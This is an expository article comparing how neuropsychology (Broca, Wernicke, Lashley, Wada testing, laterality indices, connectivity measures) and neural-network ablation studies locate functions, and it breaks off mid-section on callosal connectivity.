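# Locating functions by asymmetry and by damage, in brains and in neural networks

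## How asymmetry and damage are used to locate a function

Localisation is the claim that a particular part of a system carries out a particular function, or that the system needs that part to perform it. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, support such claims with two kinds of comparison. They compare activity during a task in a region of the left hemisphere and its homologous region, the one at the mirror position on the right. The laterality index expresses the difference as a single number. They also compare people who have lost some brain tissue with people who have not. Researchers in interpretability, who study the inner workings of trained artificial neural networks, similarly look for components that respond during a task, delete them, and measure what the network can no longer do. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias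 in Lesioned Language Models*, note that the two communities have so far worked mostly separately.

Arguments from asymmetry and from damage both conclude that a function must be located in a part of a system because the part is active while the system performs the function, or because the system performs it badly once the part is gone. Neurologists have relied on this inference for more than 150 years, and surgeons plan operations around it. But it skips some steps, and it can miss a function that is spread over many parts or depends on the wiring between them.

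### Active, needed, enough

"This region does language" can mean that the region is active while a person speaks, that the person cannot speak without it, or that activity there is enough to produce speech. People often confuse these claims, but each requires a different experiment. According to *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry*, recording from a brain yields only correlations, and an experimenter has to intervene to find causes. Silencing or removing a region tests whether the animal needs it for a function, while stimulating it tests whether activity there is enough to produce that function. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a stimulation experiment in which monkeys sorted sounds. Electrical stimulation in one auditory area, but not in another, biased the monkeys towards the choice that matched the frequency the stimulated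 cells responded to most strongly.

A region can be active during learning without being enough to trigger recall. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) tagged the cells that were active while mice learned to fear a particular place. They later reactivated the tagged cells with light, one region at a time, while the mice were somewhere harmless. In nine of the twelve regions they tried, this made the mice freeze as if remembering. The mediodorsal thalamus, a region deep in the brain, was not one of the nine, although learning had activated it strongly. The experiment does not settle whether the mice needed any of the nine, because a region that can start a memory may not be necessary for it. Even those nine regions may not have been enough on their own, since the rest of the brain was intact and the light may well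 have activated other regions through the one it reached.

Showing that a part is necessary for a function does not show how the part performs it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* is a parable in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few whose only fault is in the video output, and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how the computer draws a picture.

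### Broca, Wernicke and Lashley

Language became the model case through a handful of patients. In April 1861, Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospice near Paris, began treating a fifty-year-old man named Leborgne. Leborgne had lost his speech twenty-one years earlier and answered every question with the syllable "tan", though he could also utter a single oath when angry. He understood nearly everything. When asked how long he had been at Bicêtre, he opened his hand four times and then held up one finger, to indicate 21 years. He died within a week, and Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere, mostly in the frontal lobe.

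Leborgne's brain damage was wide by the time Broca examined it, so Broca had to work out where it had begun. For ten years Leborgne's only symptom had been the loss of speech. Then his right arm failed, and later his right leg. The tissue loss was greatest in the third frontal convolution, one of the long folds of the frontal lobe, so Broca took that fold as the probable starting point and matched it to the earliest symptom. In *Remarks on the Seat of the Faculty of Articulated Language*, he argued that a faculty that "can perish alone" must be independent of the others. He called its place in the frontal lobe "extremely probable", but said there were still too few cases to prove it, and he was less committed to a particular fold. Ten more cases followed in 1863. *Language and language disorders* recounts that by the following decade the neurologist David Ferrier treated it as settled that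 the lesion lay at the back of the left third frontal convolution. Language was by then the standard example of locating a function by asymmetry as well as by damage.

Carl Wernicke, a 26-year-old physician in Breslau, described the opposite disorder in 1874. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* (Roelofs, 2024) describes his original cases. Susanne Rother, aged 75, spoke fluently but used wrong words and understood little. At autopsy, Wernicke found damage to the upper fold of her left temporal lobe, along with general shrinkage of the brain. Rosina Peter, aged 78, could not speak but still understood, and her damage lay in the white matter (the nerve fibres) under Broca's area. Wernicke took the existence of the two disorders as "irrefutable proof that two anatomically distinct centers for language exist". Yet his model was mostly about the fibres connecting such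 centres. Repeating a heard word required a path from the centre for word sounds to the centre for speech movements, and he attributed conduction aphasia to a break in that path.

Fibres also turned out to matter in Broca's case. Broca kept Leborgne's brain whole for a museum, so he never saw how deep the damage went. Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021), in *Damage to Broca’s area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, cite a 2007 MRI study that found damage to several deep structures in both of Broca's famous specimens. They studied 134 people with strokes in the left frontal lobe, scoring how well each could describe a picture at least three months later. Damage to a stretch of white matter above the insula (a fold of cortex buried beneath the frontal and temporal lobes) predicted lasting trouble with speech. After they accounted for that damage, damage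 to Broca's area did not improve the prediction.

*The Cortical Lesion for Motor Aphasia* (1909) offers a reply to findings of this sort. It compares Broca's area to the root of a tree and its fibres to the trunk, because cutting the trunk close to the root affects the branches in the same way as destroying the root. If that explained the findings here, losing Broca's area should be at least as bad as losing the fibres. But Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues found that patients with a damaged fibre tract and a largely spared Broca's area did worse than patients with the opposite pattern. Their finding concerns only long-term outcome, and they do not dispute that Broca's area takes part in normal speech. An area can be active in speaking even if a person can manage without it months after losing it.

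The classic objection to localisation came from Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who tried to locate memory by damaging the brain and could not find it. He trained rats on mazes and removed parts of the cortex. In one experiment, described in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, he injured between 14 and 50 per cent of the cortex in 19 rats and tested whether they still knew the way out. According to Beach (1961), in *Karl Spencer Lashley*, the maze studies showed that learning suffered roughly in proportion to how much cortex Lashley had destroyed, regardless of where he had cut. Lashley called this mass action. He also taught rats to tell triangles from circles. They lost this habit if he removed the whole of the striate cortex, the main visual area, but kept it if as little as a tenth remained. Any tenth was enough, which he called equipotentiality. By 1950 he could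 report only on "what and where the memory trace is not".

These results support a narrower claim than they are often thought to. Lashley's statement of mass action, quoted by Liggieri (2026) in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*, covers only "some habits". A maze is also a poor test of localisation, since a rat can find its way by sight, touch or smell, and a larger wound will tend to remove more of these. The experiment with shapes did show some localisation, because there was no habit without striate cortex, although Lashley could not place the habit at any one spot inside that area. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) likewise gives his conclusion as being that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex.

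Later work partly supports and partly corrects Lashley's view. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes a patient known as H.M. who, after surgery on the medial temporal lobe (the inner part of the lobe behind the temple), could form no new lasting memories of events but could still retrieve old ones. Forming a memory therefore depends on a particular place, though keeping it may not depend on one in the same way. Roy and colleagues' results in mice seem to fit Lashley's suspicion that a single memory is stored across many regions. Of the 247 regions they mapped, 117 passed the statistical test for probably holding part of the memory.

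### Double dissociation

If damage in one place leaves a patient unable to speak but still able to understand, that alone doesn't show that the place serves speech and not comprehension. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* warns that in a single dissociation like this, one of the tests may be less sensitive than the other, or one of the processes harder to measure. If speaking is the more fragile ability, damage almost anywhere might give the same result.

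A double dissociation deals with that worry. Damage to one part impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another part does the reverse. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves why this is stronger evidence. Suppose a patient's comprehension score C and speech score D both depend on a single quantity p, such as the general health of the brain, and neither score falls when p rises. The argument then compares two patients.

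- Patient 1 understands less well than patient 2, so C₁ < C₂, which requires p₁ < p₂.
- Patient 1 speaks better than patient 2, so D₁ > D₂, which requires p₁ > p₂.

The two cannot both be true, so no single quantity of this kind explains the two scores. Fragility cannot explain them either, because a fragile ability may drop faster than a robust one as p declines, but the two abilities never move in opposite directions.

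A double dissociation does not establish that each function has its own compartment. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work in which distributed networks without separate modules produce double dissociations. Real cases are also less clear-cut than the definition. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* treats speech and comprehension, with Broca's and Wernicke's areas, as the prototype, but Rother's speech was also impaired. She used wrong words, which Wernicke attributed to the loss of the word sounds that normally keep speech correct.

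Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separable machinery. They say researchers usually settle for a proxy, selectivity, where a neuron or small patch of brain responds more to one function than to another. Selectivity measures activity, so it doesn't show whether the function depends on that neuron or patch.

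### Artificial networks and ablation

An artificial neural network is made of units, or neurons, that each hold one number, called an activity. To compute a unit's activity, the network multiplies the activities of the units that feed into it by numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The units form layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its input from the one before. Training adjusts the weights, of which a language model may have billions, until the network produces the right outputs, without anyone assigning a role to any particular unit.

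The activity of a layer with D units is a list of D numbers, or a point in a D-dimensional space. Each unit is an axis of that space, but a network's functions need not line up with the axes. For example, if two units have activities a and b, later layers might use a + b for grammar and a − b for meaning. The two functions are separate, because a + b can change while a − b stays the same, but both functions use both units. A combination such as a + b corresponds to a direction in the space, and a set of directions spans a subspace. Saha and colleagues make the general point that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron in a layer while leaving each in its own subspace.

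Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a running sum called the residual stream, itself a long list of numbers. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. If x is the stream at one token, a typical layer does two things in turn:

x ← x + (outputs of the attention heads)

x ← x + (output of the feed-forward neurons)

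An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. As Roll and colleagues describe it, the query and key weight matrices shape which positions the model attends to, and the value and output matrices shape what information is added to the stream. The feed-forward neurons work on each token separately. Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers with 32 heads in each. Since every component adds to the same sum, a later layer receives only the total, and a head can replace another that writes the same thing.

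Ablation is the neural-network equivalent of a lesion. The researcher deletes a component, or replaces its output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with the value it took on some other input, then runs the network again and compares its behaviour with the original. Ablation is much more controlled than a stroke because the researcher knows exactly what is missing, can put it back, and can repeat the experiment thousands of times on the same network. Broca had only one brain to examine, and the damage in it had been spreading for twenty-one years. Researchers can also do the equivalent of stimulation by setting a component to a chosen value and checking whether the behaviour follows.

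The weakness of deletion is that it can put a network into states unlike any that occurred in training, so some of the harm may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the function. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with average values instead of zeros, which partly eases this concern. They still treat an ablation as a controlled stress test, not as a measure of what the component normally does.

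A function can involve more than one part in at least three ways. Several parts may be able to do the same work (redundancy), so that removing any one of them changes little, as with Lashley's rats, which could still do visual tasks with only a tenth of their visual cortex left. The function may lie in a direction that combines many units, so that deleting one unit damages it only partly and damages other functions as well. Or it may depend on the connections between parts, so that it can be lost even when the parts themselves are healthy, as in Wernicke's account of conduction aphasia.

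## The laterality index and the Wada test before epilepsy surgery

When drugs do not control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons can sometimes help by removing the piece of brain where the seizures begin, most often in a temporal lobe, but the operation can damage language. *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation of language* (Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari, 2022) reports that 34 to 40 per cent of patients become worse at naming or reading after losing the front of the left temporal lobe, against 5 per cent after the same operation on the right. The surgeon therefore needs to know which hemisphere the patient relies on for language. Handedness is only a weak guide. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* (Voets, Ashtari and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language is on the right or on both sides in 4 to 12 per cent of right-handers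 and 22 to 30 per cent of other people, and more often in people with chronic epilepsy.

*Determination of language areas in patients with epilepsy* (Kakinuma, Osawa and colleagues, 2022) describes an 18-year-old left-handed man at Tohoku University Hospital in Japan. He had had seizures since he was four and now had several a week. Scalp recordings showed abnormal spikes towards the back of the left hemisphere, and the tissue his surgeons were considering removing overlapped with the classical language areas. When he generated verbs during functional MRI (fMRI), activity was stronger on the right. Magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of active neurons, also suggested that the right hemisphere was dominant for language. If both tests were correct, surgery on the left would carry much less risk to his speech.

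### From a scan to a number

fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have recently been active. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, software compares the signal during a language task with the signal during a control condition and computes a t-value, which is large when the difference is large relative to the noise. The analyst then chooses a threshold, and voxels with a t-value above it count as active.

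At Tohoku a neuroradiologist judged the side by eye. The alternative is to calculate a laterality index:

LI = (L − R) / (L + R)

L and R are usually the numbers of active voxels on the left and right, so LI runs from +1 (all left) to −1 (all right). The formula works for any two matched quantities, and researchers have also applied it to connections between brain regions and to artificial neurons.

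By custom, an index above +0.2 means left dominance, one below −0.2 means right dominance, and anything between is bilateral. Seghier (2008), in *Laterality index in functional MRI*, found studies using cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.3. If r is L/R, then LI = (r − 1)/(r + 1), which exceeds 0.2 when the left has more than one and a half times the activity of the right. Nothing is known to change in the brain at that ratio. The index also becomes less sensitive as r grows. Doubling r from 2 to 4 raises the index from 0.33 to 0.60, but doubling it from 10 to 20 raises the index only from 0.82 to 0.90.

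Counting voxels ignores how strongly each one responds. If 200 voxels are active on each side, the index is zero even if those on the left respond twice as strongly. Some researchers therefore use the average signal or the sum of the t-values. Bradshaw, Bishop and Woodhead (2017), in *Methodological considerations in assessment of language lateralisation with fMRI*, reviewed 76 papers and reported that most studies comparing the two approaches got more repeatable results from signal size. A repeatable index can still be wrong, however, and Baciu, Watson and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating functional MRI procedures for assessing hemispheric language dominance in neurosurgical patients*, checked both approaches against the Wada test or electrical stimulation of the cortex. Voxel counts agreed with those tests in 73 per cent of cases, and average signal in only 40 per cent. Agreement for voxel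 counts also depended on the task, at 100 per cent for one about associated meanings and 63 per cent for one about the sounds of words.

The control condition can also change the index. Suppose that understanding speech activates 300 voxels on the left and 100 on the right, an index of 0.50. Hearing any sound also activates the auditory cortex on both sides. If the control condition is silence, hearing might add 400 voxels to each side, and the index falls to 200/1,200, or 0.17. If the patient listens to tones instead, the comparison removes most of that shared activity. Seghier warns of the opposite error, where a control task that mainly activates the right hemisphere makes language look more left-sided than it is.

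The laterality index also depends on which region is measured. *Localization of beta power decrease as measure for lateralization* gives figures for eight patients whose Wada test showed left dominance. One of them had an index of 0.77 in the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, and −0.70 in Wernicke's area. Combining the activity in the two regions gives 0.19, which is just inside the bilateral range and describes neither region well. Across all eight patients, the average was 0.77 in the frontal region and 0.00 in Wernicke's area. In the full group of 14 patients with Wada results, the frontal index agreed with the Wada test in 12 and the index for Wernicke's area in nine. This is a problem for surgeons about to operate on the temporal lobe, because they would rather have a reliable result for the back of the language system than for the front.

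### Thresholds

Even with the task and region fixed, the index depends on the threshold. Suppose 400 voxels are active on the left and 300 on the right at a lenient threshold. LI is 100/700, or 0.14, and the patient counts as bilateral. A stricter threshold might leave 120 on the left and 40 on the right. LI is then 80/160, or 0.50, and the same scan shows left dominance.

The numbers are invented, but Bradshaw and colleagues describe the same pattern in real scans. As the threshold rises, the index usually rises too, reaching 1 when no active voxels are left on the weaker side. At very low thresholds, so many voxels pass on both sides that the index drops to around 0. In some people, the hemisphere that appears dominant switches as the threshold changes.

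The ratio also leaves out the total amount of activity. A patient with 10 active voxels in one hemisphere and 5 in the other has an index of 0.33, and so does a patient with 1,000 and 500. If three of the 10 voxels fell just below the threshold, the first patient's index would drop to 0.17 and the label would change to bilateral. Losing three of the 1,000 would barely change the second patient's index. The index is therefore least trustworthy in patients who moved in the scanner or struggled with the task, because their scans may have few active voxels.

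One remedy is to calculate LI at many thresholds and plot the results as a curve. If the curve rises and then levels off, the plateau shows which hemisphere is dominant. But some curves never level off, and some change when the same person is scanned again. Another option is to fix the number of active voxels and let the threshold vary between patients, so that weak and strong scans yield equal amounts of data. The analyst still has to choose the number of voxels.

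Bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated random samples from the data, avoids relying on a single threshold. Wilke and Lidzba made it easy to use by including it in a software toolbox. As Bradshaw and colleagues describe it, the software works as follows:

1. It sets a series of thresholds, from zero up to the highest t-value in the scan.
2. At each threshold it draws a random sample of the remaining t-values from the left region and another from the right.
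3. It resamples each of these many times, for example 100 times per side.
4. It calculates LI for every pairing of a left resample with a right one, which makes 10,000 values per threshold.
5. It collects the values in a histogram and keeps the middle half.
6. It averages what remains, giving more weight to the higher thresholds.

A few outlier voxels now have little influence on the result, and the procedure can also detect them. But the weighting in the last step is still a choice, and it probably pushes the final index away from zero, because stricter thresholds tend to give more lopsided indices.

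A laterality index (LI) near zero is ambiguous because it can come from a bilateral brain or from a bad scan. Looking separately at the numerator, L − R, and the denominator, L + R, helps to distinguish the two. For example, a patient with 8 active voxels on the left and 7 on the right has an LI of 0.07, and so does a patient with 800 and 700. But L + R, which measures the strength of the activity, is 15 for the first patient and 1,500 for the second. On a graph of L − R against L + R, the first patient falls in the region where there is too little activity to judge, and should have another scan. The second has plenty of activity on both sides, so "bilateral" is a reasonable reading. A computer can learn the boundaries on this graph from scans that an expert has already sorted.

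The choice of method can affect how people rank on language laterality. In *Implementation of clinically relevant and robust fMRI-based language lateralization*, Brumer, De Vita and colleagues (2020) applied four methods that do not depend on a single threshold, not including bootstrapping, to the same scans. Fifteen healthy right-handed volunteers named pictures, generated verbs and thought of words beginning with a given letter. Each method ranked the volunteers by how strongly their activity leaned to the left. The correlations between the rankings ran from 0.59 to 1.00, where 1.00 means an identical order. All the low values involved one method, which weights voxels by the square of their t-value, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.94 or higher. Rankings based on the language areas correlated with those based on the whole hemisphere at 0.75 to 0.96.

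Brumer and colleagues conclude that the choice of method is not critical, provided a hospital sticks to one. That is reasonable for ranking people, but a surgeon has to compare one patient's index with a cut-off. Two methods can rank everyone identically while giving that patient 0.15 and 0.25, which could fall on either side of it. The study also had no independent evidence of where the volunteers' language was, so the methods may share errors it could not detect.

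### The Wada test

All these indices measure activity. The Wada test comes closer to measuring whether a hemisphere is necessary for a function, since it shows what the patient can no longer do when that hemisphere is anesthetized. In 1949 Juhn Wada, a Japanese neurologist, injected the barbiturate sodium amobarbital into a patient's carotid artery to treat a prolonged seizure. The patient briefly lost language, which suggested a way to find the hemisphere responsible for it.

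Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari describe the modern procedure. A doctor passes a catheter from the groin up to the internal carotid artery on one side and takes X-ray images of the blood vessels to check that the drug will not flow into the other hemisphere or the artery that supplies the brainstem. The doctor then injects 75 to 125 milligrams of amobarbital over five to ten seconds, adding more until the opposite arm is paralysed and slow waves appear in the electrical recording from the drugged hemisphere. While the drug lasts, the patient follows one-step and two-step commands, names objects, reads sentences aloud and repeats phrases. An examiner grades each ability as normal or as mildly, moderately or severely impaired. The team first tests the side where the seizures begin, in case they have to stop early, and can repeat the test on the other side after at least half an hour.

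The Wada test has its own laterality index, which is the percentage of correct answers after the right-sided injection minus the percentage after the left-sided one. A patient who gets 90 per cent right with the right hemisphere asleep and 20 per cent with the left asleep scores +70. Scores of +50 or more usually count as left dominance, −50 or less as right dominance, and the rest as bilateral. These cut-offs are arbitrary too. Someone who gets 95 and 50 per cent scores +45 and counts as bilateral, despite failing half the questions with the left hemisphere asleep.

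Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari put serious complications at between 1.1 and 11 per cent of Wada tests, with stroke in 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. Many hospitals have switched to the anaesthetic propofol because amobarbital is no longer sold in several countries, but propofol also has side effects. *Experience of adverse events with cerebral propofol testing* cites a series in which three of 14 patients laughed and turned their head and eyes immediately after the injection.

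The test can also give a wrong answer or no answer. *Assessment of language lateralization in epilepsy patients using the super-selective Wada test* (Kakinuma, Osawa and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main causes. Some of the drug may cross to the other hemisphere through the ring of arteries at the base of the brain. It may spread unevenly and leave part of the language system awake. It may also reach areas that keep a person alert, and a confused patient will do badly on language tests whichever hemisphere serves language. In one series the paper cites, only 108 of 141 tests produced a valid assessment. In another, 8 of 15 left-dominant patients passed a test of word meaning while the left hemisphere was under the drug. Such a pass doesn't show whether the drug missed part of the language system or the right hemisphere can handle word meanings by itself.

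The Wada test has become uncommon. *Preoperative mapping techniques for brain tumor surgery* reports that 12 per cent of epilepsy centres now use it to find which side of the brain is dominant for language. *Beyond Broca and Wernicke* says it is still useful when fMRI fails, when other findings conflict, or when doctors suspect that language is on the right or on both sides.

### When the two disagree

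The largest synthesis of fMRI and Wada comparisons that Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari cite, published by their own group in 2017, covered 848 patients in 31 series. The two tests agreed in 85.4 per cent of cases (95% confidence interval 82.8 to 87.6), with individual series ranging from 60.5 to 100 per cent. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the Wada test showed left dominance in 77.2 per cent of these patients, so a doctor who assumed left dominance in everyone, without a scan, would have matched it that often.

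fMRI and the Wada test agree much less often in patients with unusual language organisation, who most need the test. *Can fMRI safely replace the Wada test for preoperative assessment* (2014) combined 22 studies of 504 patients and found 94 per cent agreement for typical left dominance but 51 per cent for atypical dominance. It recommends a Wada test whenever fMRI does not clearly show language on the left. According to *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, the American Academy of Neurology accepts fMRI as a replacement for the Wada test in deciding the side of language, but only at Level C, a weaker grade than the Level B it gives fMRI for predicting verbal memory after surgery.

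"Bilateral" is the most problematic classification. Wada tests and imaging classify similar proportions of people as bilateral, roughly 10 per cent of right-handers and 20 per cent of everyone else, but *The reliability of bilateral cerebral laterality for word generation* reports that the two methods often disagree when either gives a bilateral result. It argues that a bilateral index from imaging usually reflects weak lateralisation rather than none. Voets and colleagues worry that a clinician could take "bilateral" to mean that surgery on the left is safe. Some evidence suggests otherwise, even when the bilateral result comes from a Wada test. In one study that Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari cite, naming declined in 50 per cent of patients with bilateral Wada results after surgery on the left temporal lobe, and in 10 per cent after surgery on the right.

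When the tests conflict, either can be wrong. For the young man at Tohoku, both scans had pointed to the wrong hemisphere. Kakinuma and colleagues used a more selective form of the Wada test, in which they guided a very fine catheter into individual branches of the middle cerebral artery and injected propofol there. This artery supplies most of the language areas. Injecting the upper left branch took away his speech but spared his comprehension, while injecting the lower left branch disturbed comprehension and naming. Injecting the right side caused no language problem, though he could not read because his perception of space was impaired. The surgeons therefore placed electrodes over the left hemisphere, and found that electrical stimulation of the left temporal lobe interfered with naming and understanding. They removed the source of his seizures while avoiding that area, and his language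 was intact afterwards.

Van Rijen and Ramsey, in *Discrepant findings for Wada test and functional magnetic resonance*, report the reverse in a 34-year-old right-handed woman. Her Wada test indicated that her right hemisphere was dominant, but her fMRI showed activity on both sides, strongest on the left in Broca's area. Electrical stimulation there supported the fMRI result.

Voets and colleagues conclude that the "ground truth" about a patient's language may not be known, so comparison with the Wada test cannot show that one way of calculating LI is best. They recommend using several tasks and looking at several language regions separately. They advise against relying on an index from a single standard threshold, and recommend either a range of thresholds suited to the patient or a weighted average across thresholds. A report that uses labels such as "left" or "bilateral" should define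 them.

Outcomes after surgery would be a better standard of comparison than another test. Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari describe a study of 24 patients who had surgery on the left temporal lobe. Both fMRI and the Wada test identified every patient whose naming later declined, but both also produced many false positives. Of the patients whose naming did not decline, fMRI correctly identified 57 per cent and the Wada test 43 per cent, a small difference in a small group. Voets and colleagues point out that outcomes are also hard to interpret, because surgeons use the maps to decide what to remove, and no one can know how the same patient would have done without them.

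### From a side to a location

A clear laterality index and a clear Wada result together are good evidence that one hemisphere does more than the other for the tasks the patient performed, and that the patient cannot do those tasks normally without that hemisphere. Different tasks may give different results. *Measuring language lateralisation with different language tasks* cites Rasmussen and Milner, who reported on early Wada tests in the 1970s and found several patients whose speech functions were divided between the hemispheres.

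Neither result locates language within the hemisphere. L is a total for a whole region, so LI would be the same if all the active voxels were elsewhere in that region. The fMRI map behind the index shows where the activity was, but not which of it the patient needs. In a study of 13 patients that Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari cite, electrical stimulation during surgery confirmed only 51 per cent of the language areas that fMRI had shown around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. The ordinary Wada test shows that the patient needs something in the hemisphere, but it puts so much tissue to sleep at once that the loss of naming could come from any part of it, or from several parts together.

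Injecting the drug into a single branch of an artery locates language more precisely. Of the eight patients in the 2022 paper by Kakinuma and colleagues, three had an unusual arrangement of language between the front and back of the brain, which an ordinary Wada test could not have revealed. But the area a branch supplies may not match the area that serves a function. In a 49-year-old man, injecting the lower branch on the left impaired speech as well as comprehension, because his lower branch also supplied part of the cortex that controls movement. His surgeons had to abandon electrical mapping when the pressure inside his skull rose, and his language was impaired after they removed tissue from his left temporal lobe.

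Patients can lose some language even when surgeons preserve all the language activity on the fMRI map. Voets and colleagues cite a survey in which 17 per cent of epilepsy surgery programmes had seen this happen to at least one patient. They suggest that damage to the nerve fibres beneath the cortex, which a count of active cortical voxels does not include, may have contributed.

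## Lateralisation measured in connections instead of activity

A laterality index based on activity does not measure which other parts of the brain each region interacts with. A left region and its right counterpart can be equally active, giving an index of zero, while one interacts mainly with its own hemisphere and the other with both.

Two regions can have the same average activity but different correlations with a third. Suppose a region's activity at four successive moments is 4, 6, 4 and 6. A second region follows the same pattern, and a third goes 6, 4, 6, 4. All three average 5, but the first region's correlation is +1 with the second and −1 with the third. Functional connectivity is a correlation of this kind, taken over several minutes of scanning. Researchers often measure it with resting-state fMRI, in which the person lies in the scanner without a task.

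### Segregation and integration

For a region on the left and its homologue on the right, four numbers describe the connections:

- LL is the average correlation between the left region and the left hemisphere.
- LR is the average correlation between the left region and the right hemisphere.
- RR is the average correlation between the right region and the right hemisphere.
- RL is the average correlation between the right region and the left hemisphere.

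Two indices combine them:

segregation = (LL − LR) − (RR − RL)

integration = (LL + LR) − (RR + RL)

Segregation is positive when the left region favours its own hemisphere more than the right region favours its own. Integration is positive when the left region has the stronger connections overall, counting both hemispheres. Negative values indicate the same patterns with left and right swapped.

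In an invented example, two equally active regions have LL = 0.6, LR = 0.2, RR = 0.4 and RL = 0.4. The activity index is 0. Integration is (0.6 + 0.2) − (0.4 + 0.4), which is also 0. But segregation is (0.6 − 0.2) − (0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4, because the left region is connected mostly to its own side and the right region is connected equally to both.

So moving from activity to connections is not enough if the index combines the connections in the wrong way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Brain Lateralization in Patients with Mild Cognitive Impairment*, use an "intrinsic laterality index", which they calculate for one pair of regions at a time:

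[(LL − RL) − (RR − LR)] / (|LL| + |RL| + |RR| + |LR|)

The numerator rearranges to LL + LR − RR − RL, which is integration. With the numbers above, this index is 0/1.6 = 0, so it does not show the difference either.

### Two forms of lateralisation in different systems

Gotts, Jo and Martin (2013), in *Two distinct forms of functional lateralization in the human brain*, looked for both patterns across the whole cortex. They first had to match points on the two sides, because the two hemispheres of a brain fold slightly differently. In an interview for Medical Xpress' *Left brain, right brain* (2013), Gotts said that flipping a brain's coordinates from left to right can miss the matching point by one or two centimetres. His team instead mapped each hemisphere onto a standard surface of 36,002 points, with 74 regions marked out by the folds. They defined a point's homologue as the point on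 the other side with the most similar distances to those regions. They then correlated each point's resting activity with that of the other points and averaged the results by hemisphere.

The 18 lateralised regions fell into four clusters. Left-hemisphere regions involved in language and fine movement tended towards segregation, while right-hemisphere regions involved in attention and the perception of space tended towards integration, with stronger connections to both hemispheres. Integration makes some sense for attention, since each hemisphere's visual cortex receives only half of the visual field and something has to combine the halves.

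Both patterns also predicted scores on subtests of the Wechsler intelligence scales. People with more segregated language regions did better on vocabulary, and people with more integrated attention regions did better on visuospatial tests such as Block Design, which involves copying patterns with blocks. Gotts told Medical Xpress that the correlations with ability appeared only with the appropriate index, and that average activity alone would probably not have revealed the difference between the hemispheres. The participants were right-handed males, so the result may not hold for left-handers, whose language is more often bilateral.

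The division looks less clear in later work from the same laboratory. In *Maladaptive laterality in cortical networks related to social communication*, Persichetti, Shao and colleagues (2022) scanned 140 people and again found 18 regions. Eight showed left segregation and five showed right integration, as expected from the earlier study, but four showed left integration and one showed right segregation. The study is only a partial replication in any case, because some of the scans came from the same people as in the earlier one.

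### What the subtraction hides

Segregation and integration still compare homologues, so, like the activity index, they don't show which one is responsible for a difference between the two sides. The table below shows the earlier example with one number changed at a time.

| Case | LL | LR | RR | RL | Segregation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
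| Weaker connections within the left | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stronger connections within the right | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The last two brains differ in an obvious way, but both indices are identical.

Persichetti and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. Half of their participants were autistic, and earlier studies of activity had reported "reduced" left lateralisation for language in autism. The segregation index was also lower in the autistic group across a network of language and social regions. But this was not evidence of a weakened left-hemisphere network, because the left half of the formula, LL − LR, did not differ significantly between the groups. The right half, RR − RL, was larger in the autistic group, mainly because the right-hemisphere regions had weaker connections to the left hemisphere.

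The two measures also related differently to verbal ability. Higher LL − LR went with better vocabulary in both groups (r = 0.38 in the autistic group and 0.26 in the other). Higher RR − RL went with worse vocabulary in the autistic group (r = −0.28) and was unrelated to it in the other group. The correlations are modest, but the single index would have mixed them.

Subtraction can also make a strongly lateralised pair look symmetrical. Wang, Buckner and Liu (2014), in *Functional specialization in the human brain estimated by intrinsic hemispheric interaction*, found that the frontoparietal control network interacts strongly within each hemisphere, but in a different pattern on each side. If each half of such a network is more strongly connected to its own side than to the other by 0.3, segregation is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as for a pair connected equally to both sides.

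### Lateralised activity and the fibres between hemispheres

Gotts and colleagues measured correlations, which can arise without a direct fibre between two regions. In *The architecture of functional lateralisation and its relationship to callosal connectivity*, Karolis, Corbetta and Thiebaut de Schotten (2019) examined the fibres to find out whether regions with lateralised activity are connected differently to the opposite hemisphere.

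For activity, the researchers used Neurosynth, a database that draws on 11,406 publications to map the brain locations associated with particular terms. For each of 590 terms for cognitive processes, they corrected for differences in the hemispheres' shape, then subtracted one hemisphere's activity map from the other's. Many of the maps were near duplicates, so they reduced them to 171 statistical components, of which 25 included significantly lateralised areas.

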